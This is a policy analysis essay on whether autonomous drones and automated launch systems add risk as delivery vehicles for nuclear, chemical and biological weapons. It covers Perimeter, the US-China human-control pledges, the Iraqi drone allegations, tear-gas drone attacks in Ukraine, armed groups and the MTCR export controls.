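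Lost communications were already a problem for crewed bombers. Crews went home if they had received no order to attack by the turning point, so an enemy could in principle have defeated them by jamming the order. The designers of a nuclear drone must also decide what it does when it loses contact. If it turns back, an enemy can defeat it by jamming, which makes it a poor weapon for retaliation. If it continues to a target, its own government can't stop it, and a broken antenna might turn a patrol into a nuclear attack. The drone could wait for contact, but it would still have to turn back or attack when its fuel ran low.

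A drone has no crew who could defect with it, but an enemy may be able to capture it. In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, almost intact. Iranian engineers claimed to have lured it down with false navigation signals, while American officials blamed a malfunction. An enemy that captured a nuclear-armed drone would also get its warhead, although code locks might prevent them from detonating it. Crewed aircraft have lost nuclear weapons too. In 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain and its four hydrogen bombs fell. The US Navy took 80 days to recover the one that landed in the sea.

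Spoofing, which means deceiving a vehicle with false signals, goes back at least to 1940, when the British interfered with the radio beams that guided German bombers at night. Ballistic missiles are much harder to deceive because they steer mainly by internal instruments and receive no commands after launch. A drone that can be recalled must be able to receive commands, which an enemy can try to imitate. Good encryption makes this difficult. Removing the link is safer still, but then the drone can't be recalled.

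Apart from the way some software misreads images, these failures differ from older ones mainly in when they could happen. A ballistic missile stays in a guarded silo or submarine until someone decides to use it, and a bomber on patrol has a crew to look after its bombs. A nuclear drone on patrol would be out of human custody, perhaps for weeks, before anyone had decided to attack. Horowitz and colleagues think governments might want such drones to send signals in a crisis or to protect their ability to retaliate. Every patrol would then carry some chance of loss, theft or an accidental attack, even when no leader wanted a war. A drone that stayed in its hangar until the order came would avoid most of this risk.

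### Perimeter and the automated order

A country can automate the decision to launch without having any autonomous vehicles, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how the system worked once somebody had switched it on:

1. Sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the country's leaders.
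3. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too, and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

On this account, the machine determined who could launch, but an officer still decided whether to do so. Maas and colleagues also mention a small number of human operators, but describe a system set up to launch the arsenal more or less automatically. The officer may have been a weak check in any case, because he would have known that the sensors had detected explosions and that Moscow was silent, and would have had very little time or means to find out more.

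Perimeter was built to launch ordinary missiles, which would fly to preset targets and could not be recalled, whether a person or a machine gave the order. Poseidon may be the reverse, a new autonomous vehicle that a person must launch. Automating both the launch decision and the vehicle would be worse than automating either alone, because a crew can catch some of a machine's mistakes. For example, bomber crews sent out by a false alarm would have hours to learn that Moscow had not been destroyed.

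One motive for automating the launch decision is fear of losing the chance to retaliate, and another is coercion. It is hard to convincingly threaten a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, since carrying out the threat would be ruinous. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that leaders could make the threat more believable by giving up control to a machine, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the car.

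They tested this on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, who read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia with different kinds of Russian threat. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. All three samples gave some evidence that automated threats worked even better, but the results were inconsistent. The public, but not the members of parliament, thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. A survey about an imaginary crisis is weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave in a real one. Still, if automation does make threats more effective, that is a reason to automate the launch decision much more than the vehicle, because a threat has to work before anyone launches anything.

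Some American commentators have called for the United States to have a system like Perimeter. Maas and colleagues report that senior US defence officials rejected the idea, and that Chinese military AI programmes did not appear to focus on automated launch.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

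The 2024 statement covers the decision to launch but not the vehicle that carries the weapon. Either country could comply while sending nuclear-armed drones on patrol for weeks, as long as any order to attack came from a person. Even Perimeter might comply, if the officer in the bunker counted as human control. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) noted that France and the United Kingdom had issued similar statements, and urged Washington and Beijing to work out how to implement and verify their commitment. In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was still calling for expert-level talks on AI in nuclear operations, and it urged Donald Trump to reaffirm the commitment to human control (CNAS, 2026).

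US policy covers carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as making it. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out such a decision. Neither text clearly requires anyone to be able to stop a vehicle on its way. An officer who turns a launch key has taken a positive human action, even though nobody can stop the missile afterwards.

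The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons does cover the vehicle. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A weapon that cannot stay within the time and area they intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. But the directive does not require a crew, and as a departmental rule it is easier to change than a statute. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign-policy group, recommended that federal law require a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

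The most recent and vaguest promise comes from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a television interview the next day, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). AsiaOne's report quotes no written text of the agreement.

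China's official account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention military or nuclear decisions. The written results of the leaders' September summit contained no pledge on human control. They provided for a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

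If Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement covers the decision to launch any major military operation, nuclear or not, which makes it broader than the 2024 statement. His remark about autonomous action might also apply to the vehicle. But he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major operation should begin without a human involved, and a person could follow that rule while launching a drone that nobody could recall. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since it could describe a person who approves whatever a machine recommends. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

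Both countries declined to join a broader declaration on military AI at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. None of these promises binds Russia, which inherited Perimeter and is building Poseidon. At a United Nations debate on AI weapons in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first, but said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

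## Chemical and biological payloads

Chemical and biological weapons are less dependable than nuclear ones because bad weather or protective clothing can make an otherwise deadly attack fail. If poor delivery has kept these weapons rare, a vehicle that delivers them well could add a lot of risk, even when the attacker already owns missiles. The vehicle would add much less risk if the main difficulty is getting the agent or deciding to use it.

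The answer also depends on the kind of agent. Chemical agents such as sarin and non-contagious biological agents such as anthrax harm only the people they reach, while a contagious agent such as smallpox keeps spreading after the attack. Fetter estimated that a missile with a chemical warhead would kill hundreds or a few thousand people, and that one with anthrax would kill tens of thousands, about as many as a Hiroshima-sized bomb.

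### The argument that drones solve the delivery problem

Zachary Kallenborn, who regards some drone swarms as WMD, made the fullest case with Philipp Bleek, who teaches nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute. Their War on the Rocks article, *Drones of Mass Destruction*, defines a swarm as a group of uncrewed vehicles that share an objective and adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. They largely agree with Bogosian about nuclear weapons, writing that a nuclear warhead already does so much damage that better delivery is unlikely to change the character of nuclear war. They think better delivery matters more for chemical and biological weapons.

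According to Kallenborn and Bleek, armed forces have mostly neglected chemical and biological weapons for several reasons. Weather and terrain often weaken the agent, troops in protective gear may escape harm, and people detest the weapons, partly because they kill indiscriminately. The two argue that drone swarms could reduce all these drawbacks. Drones that sense the conditions around them could make an attack more reliable, and drones that look for particular targets could spare bystanders and would need less agent. A swarm could also carry a mixture of weapons, using a chemical attack to force soldiers into clumsy protective suits just before a conventional attack.

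In the formula, greater reliability would raise s or h. Sparing bystanders could raise w, because governments would find the weapon easier to justify. Kallenborn and Bleek give an example of how indiscriminate effects can end a programme. In 1968 nerve agent drifted from an American test site in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. Public anger helped prompt a review of the country's chemical and biological weapons, after which President Nixon ended the biological programme. If the agent had stayed on the site, that programme might have lasted longer.

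The claim that drones need less agent matters most here because it links the two barriers. If it is right, an attacker who can make only a little agent could harm more people with it. But if each drone targets one person or a small group, the number of drones limits the death toll, much as it does for a swarm carrying explosives. Kallenborn and Bleek don't estimate how much less agent drones would need.

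Kallenborn and Bleek caution that even if chemical and biological weapons became more usable, international law, public opinion or political leaders might still prevent their return. Swarms could also help defenders find hidden stockpiles, detect an attack and map the contaminated area. Kallenborn and Bleek expect swarms to help defenders less than attackers, because attacks are rare and nobody is sure how to build reliable detectors that fit on drones.

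The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, calls chemical or biological use an "acute concern" in its *Fact Sheet* (2023) on autonomous weapons, and says drones are much better suited to delivery than missiles. It doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that a drone flies slowly and under control, while a ballistic warhead arrives faster than sound. But crewed aircraft can also fly slowly and under control, and Bogosian's list included bombers.

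### Uncrewed, cheap, numerous or autonomous

The fact sheet cites Ukrainian forces' use of cheap drones to drop old Soviet anti-tank grenades on Russian tanks as evidence that autonomous weapons are spreading. But a pilot on the ground normally flies such a drone and decides when to drop the grenade, so the example shows the appeal of small drones but is little evidence of autonomy.

Most arguments about drones and chemical weapons mix up these properties in the same way. One way to separate them is to ask whether an advantage would remain if a person flew each drone remotely or a simple autopilot kept it on a preset route.

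| Claimed advantage | Where it comes from | Does it remain without autonomous targeting? |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot is at risk | Uncrewed | Yes |
| More attackers can afford it | Cheap | Yes |
| The attacker can lose many vehicles | Cheap and numerous | Yes |
| Operators need little training | Autonomous steering | Yes, with an ordinary autopilot |
| It suits these agents better than a missile does | None of the four, since crewed aircraft share the advantage | Yes |
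| Investigators struggle to trace it | Uncrewed, and cheap enough to be common | Yes |
| Chemical and conventional attacks can work together | Numerous | Mostly, because human pilots can coordinate |
| It responds to changing conditions | Autonomous | Only as far as pilots can keep up |
| It searches for particular targets | Autonomous | Only as far as pilots can keep up |

Kallenborn and Bleek rely most on the last two advantages. Autonomy matters for these advantages mainly when there are more drones than pilots. One person can steer one drone towards a target, but an attacker with 500 drones would need either 500 pilots or drones that steer themselves.

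Autonomy can also help if the defenders jam the pilot's radio link, but the drones in a swarm still need to communicate with each other. Kallenborn and Bleek warn that disrupting this communication disrupts the swarm, and that an enemy might hijack the swarm by hacking it or feeding it false information. A drone that follows a preset route in radio silence avoids these dangers, but it lacks the abilities that make a swarm attractive.

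### The agent as the harder step

Pilotless aircraft could follow a preset route long before modern AI. The V-1 held its course to London in 1944 without a computer. If navigation had been the obstacle, governments with chemical or biological programmes could have built such aircraft decades ago, and most of them had other delivery vehicles. In 1988, Iraq used ordinary military aircraft to attack the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons, killing thousands of people.

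Attackers outside government have had more trouble with the agent than with delivering it. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that employed its own scientists, released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but nobody is known to have caught the disease. Researchers later identified the bacteria as a strain used in animal vaccines, so a better delivery vehicle would not have made the attack succeed. In 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The sarin was impure and the delivery was crude, and both probably limited the number of deaths.

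The anthrax letters of 2001 support both sides. Somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who worked with anthrax, although he died before any trial. The mail was good enough for someone who already had the agent to carry out an attack, but it was poorly suited to killing large numbers of people, and a better delivery method might have killed many more. Delivery can therefore limit h even when it doesn't prevent an attack.

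AI may be starting to make chemical and biological agents themselves easier to produce. However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. Newer models are more capable. The AI company Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower risk threshold, which covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). But in November it judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

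If chemical and biological agents become easier to get, delivery will make up more of the remaining difficulty. A delivery vehicle that adds little risk today could then add more, even if it doesn't improve.

### The Iraqi drones

In October 2002 the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* told the public that Iraq was developing a drone that most analysts believed was "probably" intended to deliver biological agents. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, made similar claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003, a month before the invasion. The allegation was mistaken, but even if it had been true, the drone would have been one option among several, since the CIA document also listed bombs, missiles and covert operatives as ways for Iraq to deliver such agents.

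The evidence was thin. Only one report from a human source linked the small drones to chemical or biological weapons, according to the *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by a commission that President George W. Bush appointed to explain the failure. Analysts had mostly reasoned from Iraq's past projects. Iraq had admitted trying to turn a MiG-21 fighter into a pilotless aircraft for biological agents, and a later project to convert the L-29, a training jet, looked like its successor. When the L-29 project ran into trouble, analysts inferred that the new small drones were meant for the same purpose.

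The US Air Force's director of intelligence dissented. He argued that the drones' small size suggested reconnaissance, and that delivering an agent was an "inherent capability" of such aircraft but probably not the reason Iraq was building them. The other agencies gave too little weight to this distinction between capability and intent.

The claim that the drones might also threaten the United States was based on an Iraqi buyer's attempt to purchase autopilots together with software that mapped the 50 American states. He said he had not meant to buy American maps, and a CIA analyst later found that the supplier's website had offered the software in the way he described. By early March 2003, the CIA was telling policymakers that Iraq's intention was an open question.

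After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of about 1,400 specialists, found a small autonomous drone intended for reconnaissance and a prototype for electronic warfare. According to the commission's *Case Study*, both had the range, payload, guidance and autonomy to deliver a biological agent. The group found no evidence that Iraq planned to use them that way, and no stockpile of biological agent.

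UN inspectors reported in August 2004 that they had found "no technical evidence" that Iraq had been developing drones able to deliver banned weapons or fly beyond the permitted 150 km, according to the Arms Control Association's *More U.S. Claims on Iraq WMD Rebutted*. The two investigations disagreed about what the drones could do, but neither found that Iraq had built them for biological weapons.

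The older projects were real, though. In *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, Feickert (2004) reports that Iraq had converted a MiG-21 to fly by remote control by January 1991 and cancelled the programme that year. It worked on the L-29 intermittently from 1995 to 2001. The Survey Group judged that the MiG-21 was meant for chemical and biological weapons, and statements by senior Iraqi officials suggested the same of the L-29. Iraq evidently wanted pilotless aircraft for this purpose long before modern AI was available.

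In 1991 Iraq had biological agents but no pilotless aircraft ready to deliver them. By 2002 it had drones that, in the Survey Group's view, could probably have delivered them, but it no longer had any agents. Iraq has admitted that before the 1991 war it also loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, but the missiles it fired in that war all carried conventional warheads. Since it had both an agent and a way to deliver it, the most plausible restraint was fear of retaliation, which the formula includes in w.

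Iraq never attacked anyone with these drones, so the case gives no evidence of how many people such a drone could kill. The allegation about them did, however, become part of the public argument for a war.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Unlike in the Iraqi case, there is a record of actual use in the war in Ukraine, though of a much milder chemical, the tear gas CS, which police use against crowds. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of CS as a method of warfare, but it is an irritant and would not normally count as a weapon of mass destruction. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions filled with tear gas or toxic chemicals, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026).

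The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, was slow to confirm any of this. In May 2024 it called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated", the Kyiv Independent reported. Ukraine then asked it to examine particular incidents. OPCW (2024) confirmed CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench, and OPCW (2025) confirmed it in grenades from dugouts at other front-line positions.

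The third investigation involved a recovered drone. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), Ukrainian border guards near Mariivka intercepted the video signal from an approaching drone on 28 February 2025 and watched its flight on a screen. Their commander decided to shoot when it was about 30 metres away. The drone hit the ground and burned, and the guards found two tear-gas grenades with the wreckage. Two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in the grenades and traces of it on the drone's frame.

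This was a first-person-view drone, flown by a pilot watching video from its camera. Nothing in the report suggests that the drone chose its own target. The guards could follow it because it was broadcasting video. A fully autonomous drone need not do that, so autonomy might have removed the warning that gave them time to react.

Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukraine sent the OPCW's 193 member states the first investigation to link the use of tear gas in the war to Russia's military. The investigators concluded that a Mavic 3, a small commercial drone, had dropped one grenade on a border-guard post near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. The OPCW judged Ukraine's handling of the evidence consistent with OPCW standards, and its designated laboratories had confirmed the presence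 of CS, a type of tear gas.

*Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) notes that the OPCW has not itself named Russia as responsible. The OPCW's earlier mandate was to establish whether the grenades came from the front line and "never to look at where the grenades came from" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). Russia denies using illegal munitions. Its envoy says the new 79-page report relies on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

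It took 26 months for anyone to publish a formal attribution of one grenade, even though the two armies faced each other across a known front line. This partly supports Aguirre's worry that such weapons are hard to trace. But the drone was an ordinary commercial model, so autonomy did not cause the difficulty.

Casualties are few relative to the number of incidents. In July 2025, Ukraine (2025) reported more than 9,905 cases since February 2023 and 2,591 soldiers who had sought medical care, or about one for every four cases. It added that the overwhelming majority of cases involved munitions of unspecified type, so the total can't be read as a count of drone attacks. A later Ukrainian statement reported almost 11,000 cases and 2,862 soldiers, nearly the same ratio.

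A low injury rate from tear gas is weak evidence of what a lethal agent would do. It also understates the gas's military effect, because some of the harm comes afterwards from ordinary weapons. Reuters has reported Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then fire on them. Kallenborn and Bleek predicted this kind of combined attack, but they expected swarms to make it attractive, and Russia appears to have done it without one.

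The war in Ukraine is more informative about willingness to use lethal chemical weapons. Russia has large numbers of drones and inherited one of the world's most advanced chemical weapons programmes. If the lack of a cheap delivery vehicle were the only obstacle to lethal chemical warfare, we would expect to have seen it in nearly five years of fighting. In 2024 the US government accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, which the Kremlin denied. The three OPCW reports identified tear gas. Drones may well have made it easier to use irritants often and in small amounts, but no drone has been confirmed to have delivered a nerve agent in this war.

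### When the agent spreads by itself

Kallenborn's comparisons leave out contagious agents. In a talk described in *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, he likened swarms to chemical weapons, "non-contagious biological weapons" and perhaps low-yield nuclear weapons. The omission makes sense because contagious agents spread mostly through infected people.

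The delivery vehicle may matter little for a contagious disease. Suppose that each case leads to two more, and that one outbreak begins with 10 cases while another, because of much better delivery, begins with 1,000. After seven rounds of infection, the smaller outbreak is producing 1,280 new cases a round, more than the larger one began with. The hundredfold improvement in delivery therefore gives a head start of less than seven rounds. If nothing stops either outbreak, both will eventually infect about the same share of the population.

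Infecting more people at the start still has some value to an attacker, because a very small outbreak may die out by chance, or health officials may trace and isolate every case. Better delivery would matter more for a disease that barely spreads than for one that spreads easily. The diseases most able to kill millions spread easily, and for them the hard steps are obtaining the agent and deciding to release it even though it could spread back to the attacker's own country.

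The delivery vehicle therefore tends to matter least for the biological agents that could most easily cause a global catastrophe. It matters a great deal for chemical agents, but even a chemical attack that killed several thousand people would fall far short of a million deaths. The case that autonomous weapons add catastrophic risk is strongest for non-contagious biological agents. By Fetter's estimates, one successful attack with such an agent could kill tens of thousands of people, and the toll depends heavily on delivery. But killing a million people across several regions would take many successful attacks, and an attacker able to make that much reliable agent would probably be a state that already had aircraft.

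## Who gains a delivery system they could not otherwise get

Bogosian assumes that attackers already have other delivery vehicles. This is less likely to hold for poorer attackers, though even the poorest can usually rent a truck to carry the weapon.

| Attacker | What it can use without autonomous vehicles | What autonomous vehicles add |
|---|---|---|
| Major nuclear power | Intercontinental missiles, bombers, submarines | Insurance against future defences |
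| Small state | Aircraft, artillery, often short-range missiles, ships | Cheap long range, and another way past defences |
| Armed group with a state sponsor | Rockets and missiles from the sponsor, boats, trucks | Accurate long-range strikes without an air force |
| Small cell or lone attacker | Trucks, the post, people on foot | A way over fences and guards, and distance from the scene |

### Small states

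Nearly all the states with chemical or biological programmes in Shuey's survey had aircraft and missiles, but many lacked long-range ones. A state that could never afford missiles of the same range could use Shahed-type drones to threaten distant cities. These drones could not carry the kind of nuclear warhead a new nuclear state could build, so the gain applies only to chemical and biological payloads.

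Autonomous drones help a small state most when the target is poorly defended and out of range of the state's aircraft, or when the state can launch enough drones at once to overwhelm the defenders. In other cases the gain is smaller. The state's old aircraft would probably get through weak air defences within their range anyway, and most drones would fail against strong defences, as they do over Ukraine.

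A new nuclear state whose bomb is too heavy for its missiles could send it by ship. Satellites would have no launch to detect, but the leaders would have to trust a crew with one of their few warheads for weeks. An uncrewed vessel would remove the need to trust a crew, but the warhead would be out of the leaders' possession for just as long.

So far the drone trade has mostly supplied armies that already had aircraft and missiles. The United States and Iran account for 86 percent of military drone exports, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute data reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026).

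How far autonomous weapons spread beyond such buyers depends on the kind of weapon. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls their spread inevitable but separates basic "minimum viable product" weapons from standard military models and "boutique" systems. The three kinds differ greatly in their risks and in what they require of users. An armed group would find the basic kind easiest to get, while a small state could buy the standard military models.

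*Sending Up a Flare*, Leif Monnett's study for a Swiss institute of international law, examines which autonomous weapons spread, to whom and how fast. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have neglected their proliferation, according to the Geneva Academy's *New Report Highlights Risks Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2024).

Aguirre and Bogosian nearly agree about who might carry out attacks that would kill more than a thousand people. Aguirre considers small states that make or buy autonomous weapons a far greater risk than terrorist groups, and Bogosian doubts that a terrorist group could carry out an attack on that scale. But Aguirre adds that weapons leak out of states' control, as the effort to secure Soviet arsenals after the Cold War showed.

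### Armed groups

The armed groups with the best drones have usually had a state sponsor. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, a brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, trace the first known insurgent drone programme to Hezbollah, which flew Iranian-made drones over Israel as early as 2004. The Houthis in Yemen, also with Iranian help, have attacked Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel with long-range drones. Iran has also helped them with ballistic missiles, which they have fired at the same three countries, so drones were not their only way to reach those targets.

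Islamic State adapted consumer drones. An American general recalled that the group had 12 armed drones in the air at once during the battle for Mosul in 2016. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* concludes that the group's drones caused alarm and delayed operations but did little serious damage.

*Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) explains why terrorists would struggle to fly more than a dozen drones at once. Anyone can order 50 drones online, but most terrorist cells have only a handful of members to fly them. The paper cites research suggesting that a pilot's performance collapses beyond about four drones at a time. By that measure, 50 drones need 12 or 13 pilots, who would also have to coordinate with one another. The alternative is software that lets the drones share information and avoid collisions, or guides them to preset targets without a pilot.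 States have demonstrated such swarms, but the technology is much more demanding than an ordinary drone's.

Affordable drones also carry only a few pounds each. Kallenborn and colleagues ask why terrorists would accept that limit when they could fill a rental truck with explosives, as the Oklahoma City bombers did in 1995, killing 168 people.

*A Plague of Locusts* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022), the longer study behind the article, weighs the attractions of using many drones against the drawbacks. The attacks could kill many people, expose the attackers to less danger, hit targets precisely, face few countermeasures and attract publicity. But they require a lot of skill, take a long time to learn and may fail. The study names jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants as the most likely users, and suggests that they could build the capability themselves, get it from a state, steal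 it or hack into someone else's drones.

This assessment was theoretical, with few real cases to draw on, but its prediction about who would act first soon came true. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its assault on Israel. According to Paterson and Khalil, the drones destroyed surveillance equipment, which delayed the Israeli response, and also attacked troops, first responders and civilians. Gunmen on the ground did most of the killing, and the drones added to the toll largely by helping them get into Israel.

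Autonomy in the strict sense would help armed groups more than states, because it removes the need for pilots, whom these groups lack. Paterson and Khalil think AI already reduces the skill an operator needs by helping with navigation and object recognition. Building an autonomous system from scratch still takes advanced programming, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test it. AI coding tools are quickly making the programming easier, but a group would still have to test a fleet of drones without attracting police attention.

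In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb damaged or destroyed dozens of Russian military aircraft using drones launched from deep inside Russia. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center argues that any actor can now make precise strikes at long range because the hardware and software are available to everyone. The parts are available, but it is doubtful that any actor could carry out such an operation, which a state intelligence service spent more than a year preparing. Ukraine said it used 117 drones with about as many pilots. The drones also travelled most of the way hidden in trucks, so the operation still depended on an older delivery method.

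Plots outside war zones have been much smaller. In 2011 the FBI arrested a man who planned to fly three drones with explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol. Two drones failed to kill President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in 2018. Police stopped two plots in the United States in 2024 and one in Belgium in 2025. Nearly all these cases involved only explosives. A possible exception was the case of a British PhD student whom police arrested in 2023 for building a drone for Islamic State. Prosecutors said it was meant to carry a bomb or a chemical weapon.

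### Aum Shinrikyo's helicopters

Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of whether a group without an aircraft gives up or finds another way to deliver a weapon. The cult had a chemical agent and an interest in uncrewed aircraft. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and controlled some two dozen properties in Japan, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

In 1993 or 1994 the cult paid the equivalent of $36,000 for two remote-controlled helicopters. The seller was worried enough to alert the police, who did not follow up. Cult members then crashed one helicopter into a tree and the other into the ground.

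Many writers state that Aum meant to use the helicopters in a chemical attack. Scheu and Bleek, in *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*, traced the claim through dozens of sources and found that all the real evidence came from a few passages in one book. About two-thirds of the other sources cited something that had no solid source. Aum seems to have bought the helicopters, but it is unclear how seriously the cult considered such an attack.

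Aum Shinrikyo carried out its attacks without them. In 1990 it tried to release a toxin from trucks near US military bases and Japan's parliament, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. In June 1994 it released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In the 1995 subway attack, members carried the sarin onto the trains themselves.

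Losing the helicopters therefore did not stop Aum from attacking, and keeping them would hardly have raised w, its willingness to attack. Any added risk would have come from a higher h, the number of deaths. The increase would equal the deaths from a helicopter attack minus the deaths from the attacks Aum carried out anyway, which nobody can estimate well. Aum's impure sarin would have limited the deaths whichever vehicle it used.

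A similar group today would probably not crash its aircraft, because modern drones have ordinary autopilots, which keep them steady but do not choose targets.

One cult is also a small, biased sample. A group that abandoned its plans because it had no suitable vehicle would leave little evidence, so we are more likely to know about a group that found a substitute.

### Export controls

The main international restriction on delivery vehicles is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987. Its 35 members coordinate their export rules voluntarily. Category I of the MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) includes any complete rocket or uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these systems. The founders chose 500 kg because a crude nuclear warhead weighs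 roughly that much.

Drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload are in Category II, and governments decide case by case whether to allow their export. The regime does not generally control drones that fall short of both limits, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

A rule based on weight and range works much better for nuclear warheads, which are heavy, than for other payloads. A Shahed can fly more than six times the threshold distance but carries only a tenth of the threshold weight, so it belongs in Category II. Ten Shaheds together can carry the threshold weight, but the limit applies to each vehicle separately. Small commercial drones fall below both limits, regardless of how many someone buys. The limits cover only rockets and uncrewed aircraft, so they don't apply to underwater vehicles such as Poseidon. The regime also expressly excludes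 crewed aircraft. A drone's ability to choose its own target doesn't affect its category.

The regime's "catch-all" controls are a partial remedy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members should presume against exporting any missile or listed item if they judge that the buyer intends to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also require a licence for unlisted items once they have warned the exporter of such a use. These controls work only if a government knows or suspects what the buyer intends. Iran, one of the two largest exporters of military drones, is not a member of the regime.

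The United States has meanwhile loosened how it applies the rules. In 2020 it began treating some Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II. In September 2025 it announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters. According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025), the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, which are large armed drones.

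This policy applies something like Bogosian's argument. Saudi Arabia already flies American F-15 fighters, which are faster than an MQ-9 and carry far more, so the drones would hardly improve its ability to deliver any payload. RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 also played down the danger that drone exports would spread delivery systems for WMD. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and calls the spread of American drones and missiles to chosen countries part of the solution. According to the Congressional Research Service, former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could later justify relaxing them for conventionally armed cruise and ballistic missiles, which would matter more.

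Newer export rules are based on more than weight and range. A US rule in the Federal Register (2026) made it easier to export some long-range cargo drones and spraying drones to close allies, provided they stay below the Category I threshold, but it kept a separate control on spraying drones regardless of range.

China's revised controls, which took effect on 18 November 2026, go further in this direction. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that they cover autopilots designed for drones, drones that can stay in the air for three hours or more, and certain radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. Unlike a weight limit, restrictions on autopilots and control stations make it harder for armed groups to overcome their shortage of pilots. *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone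 Parts Used by Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the controls also cover components Russia uses in its Shaheds, and that Ukraine welcomed them. It is not yet clear how strictly China will enforce the controls.

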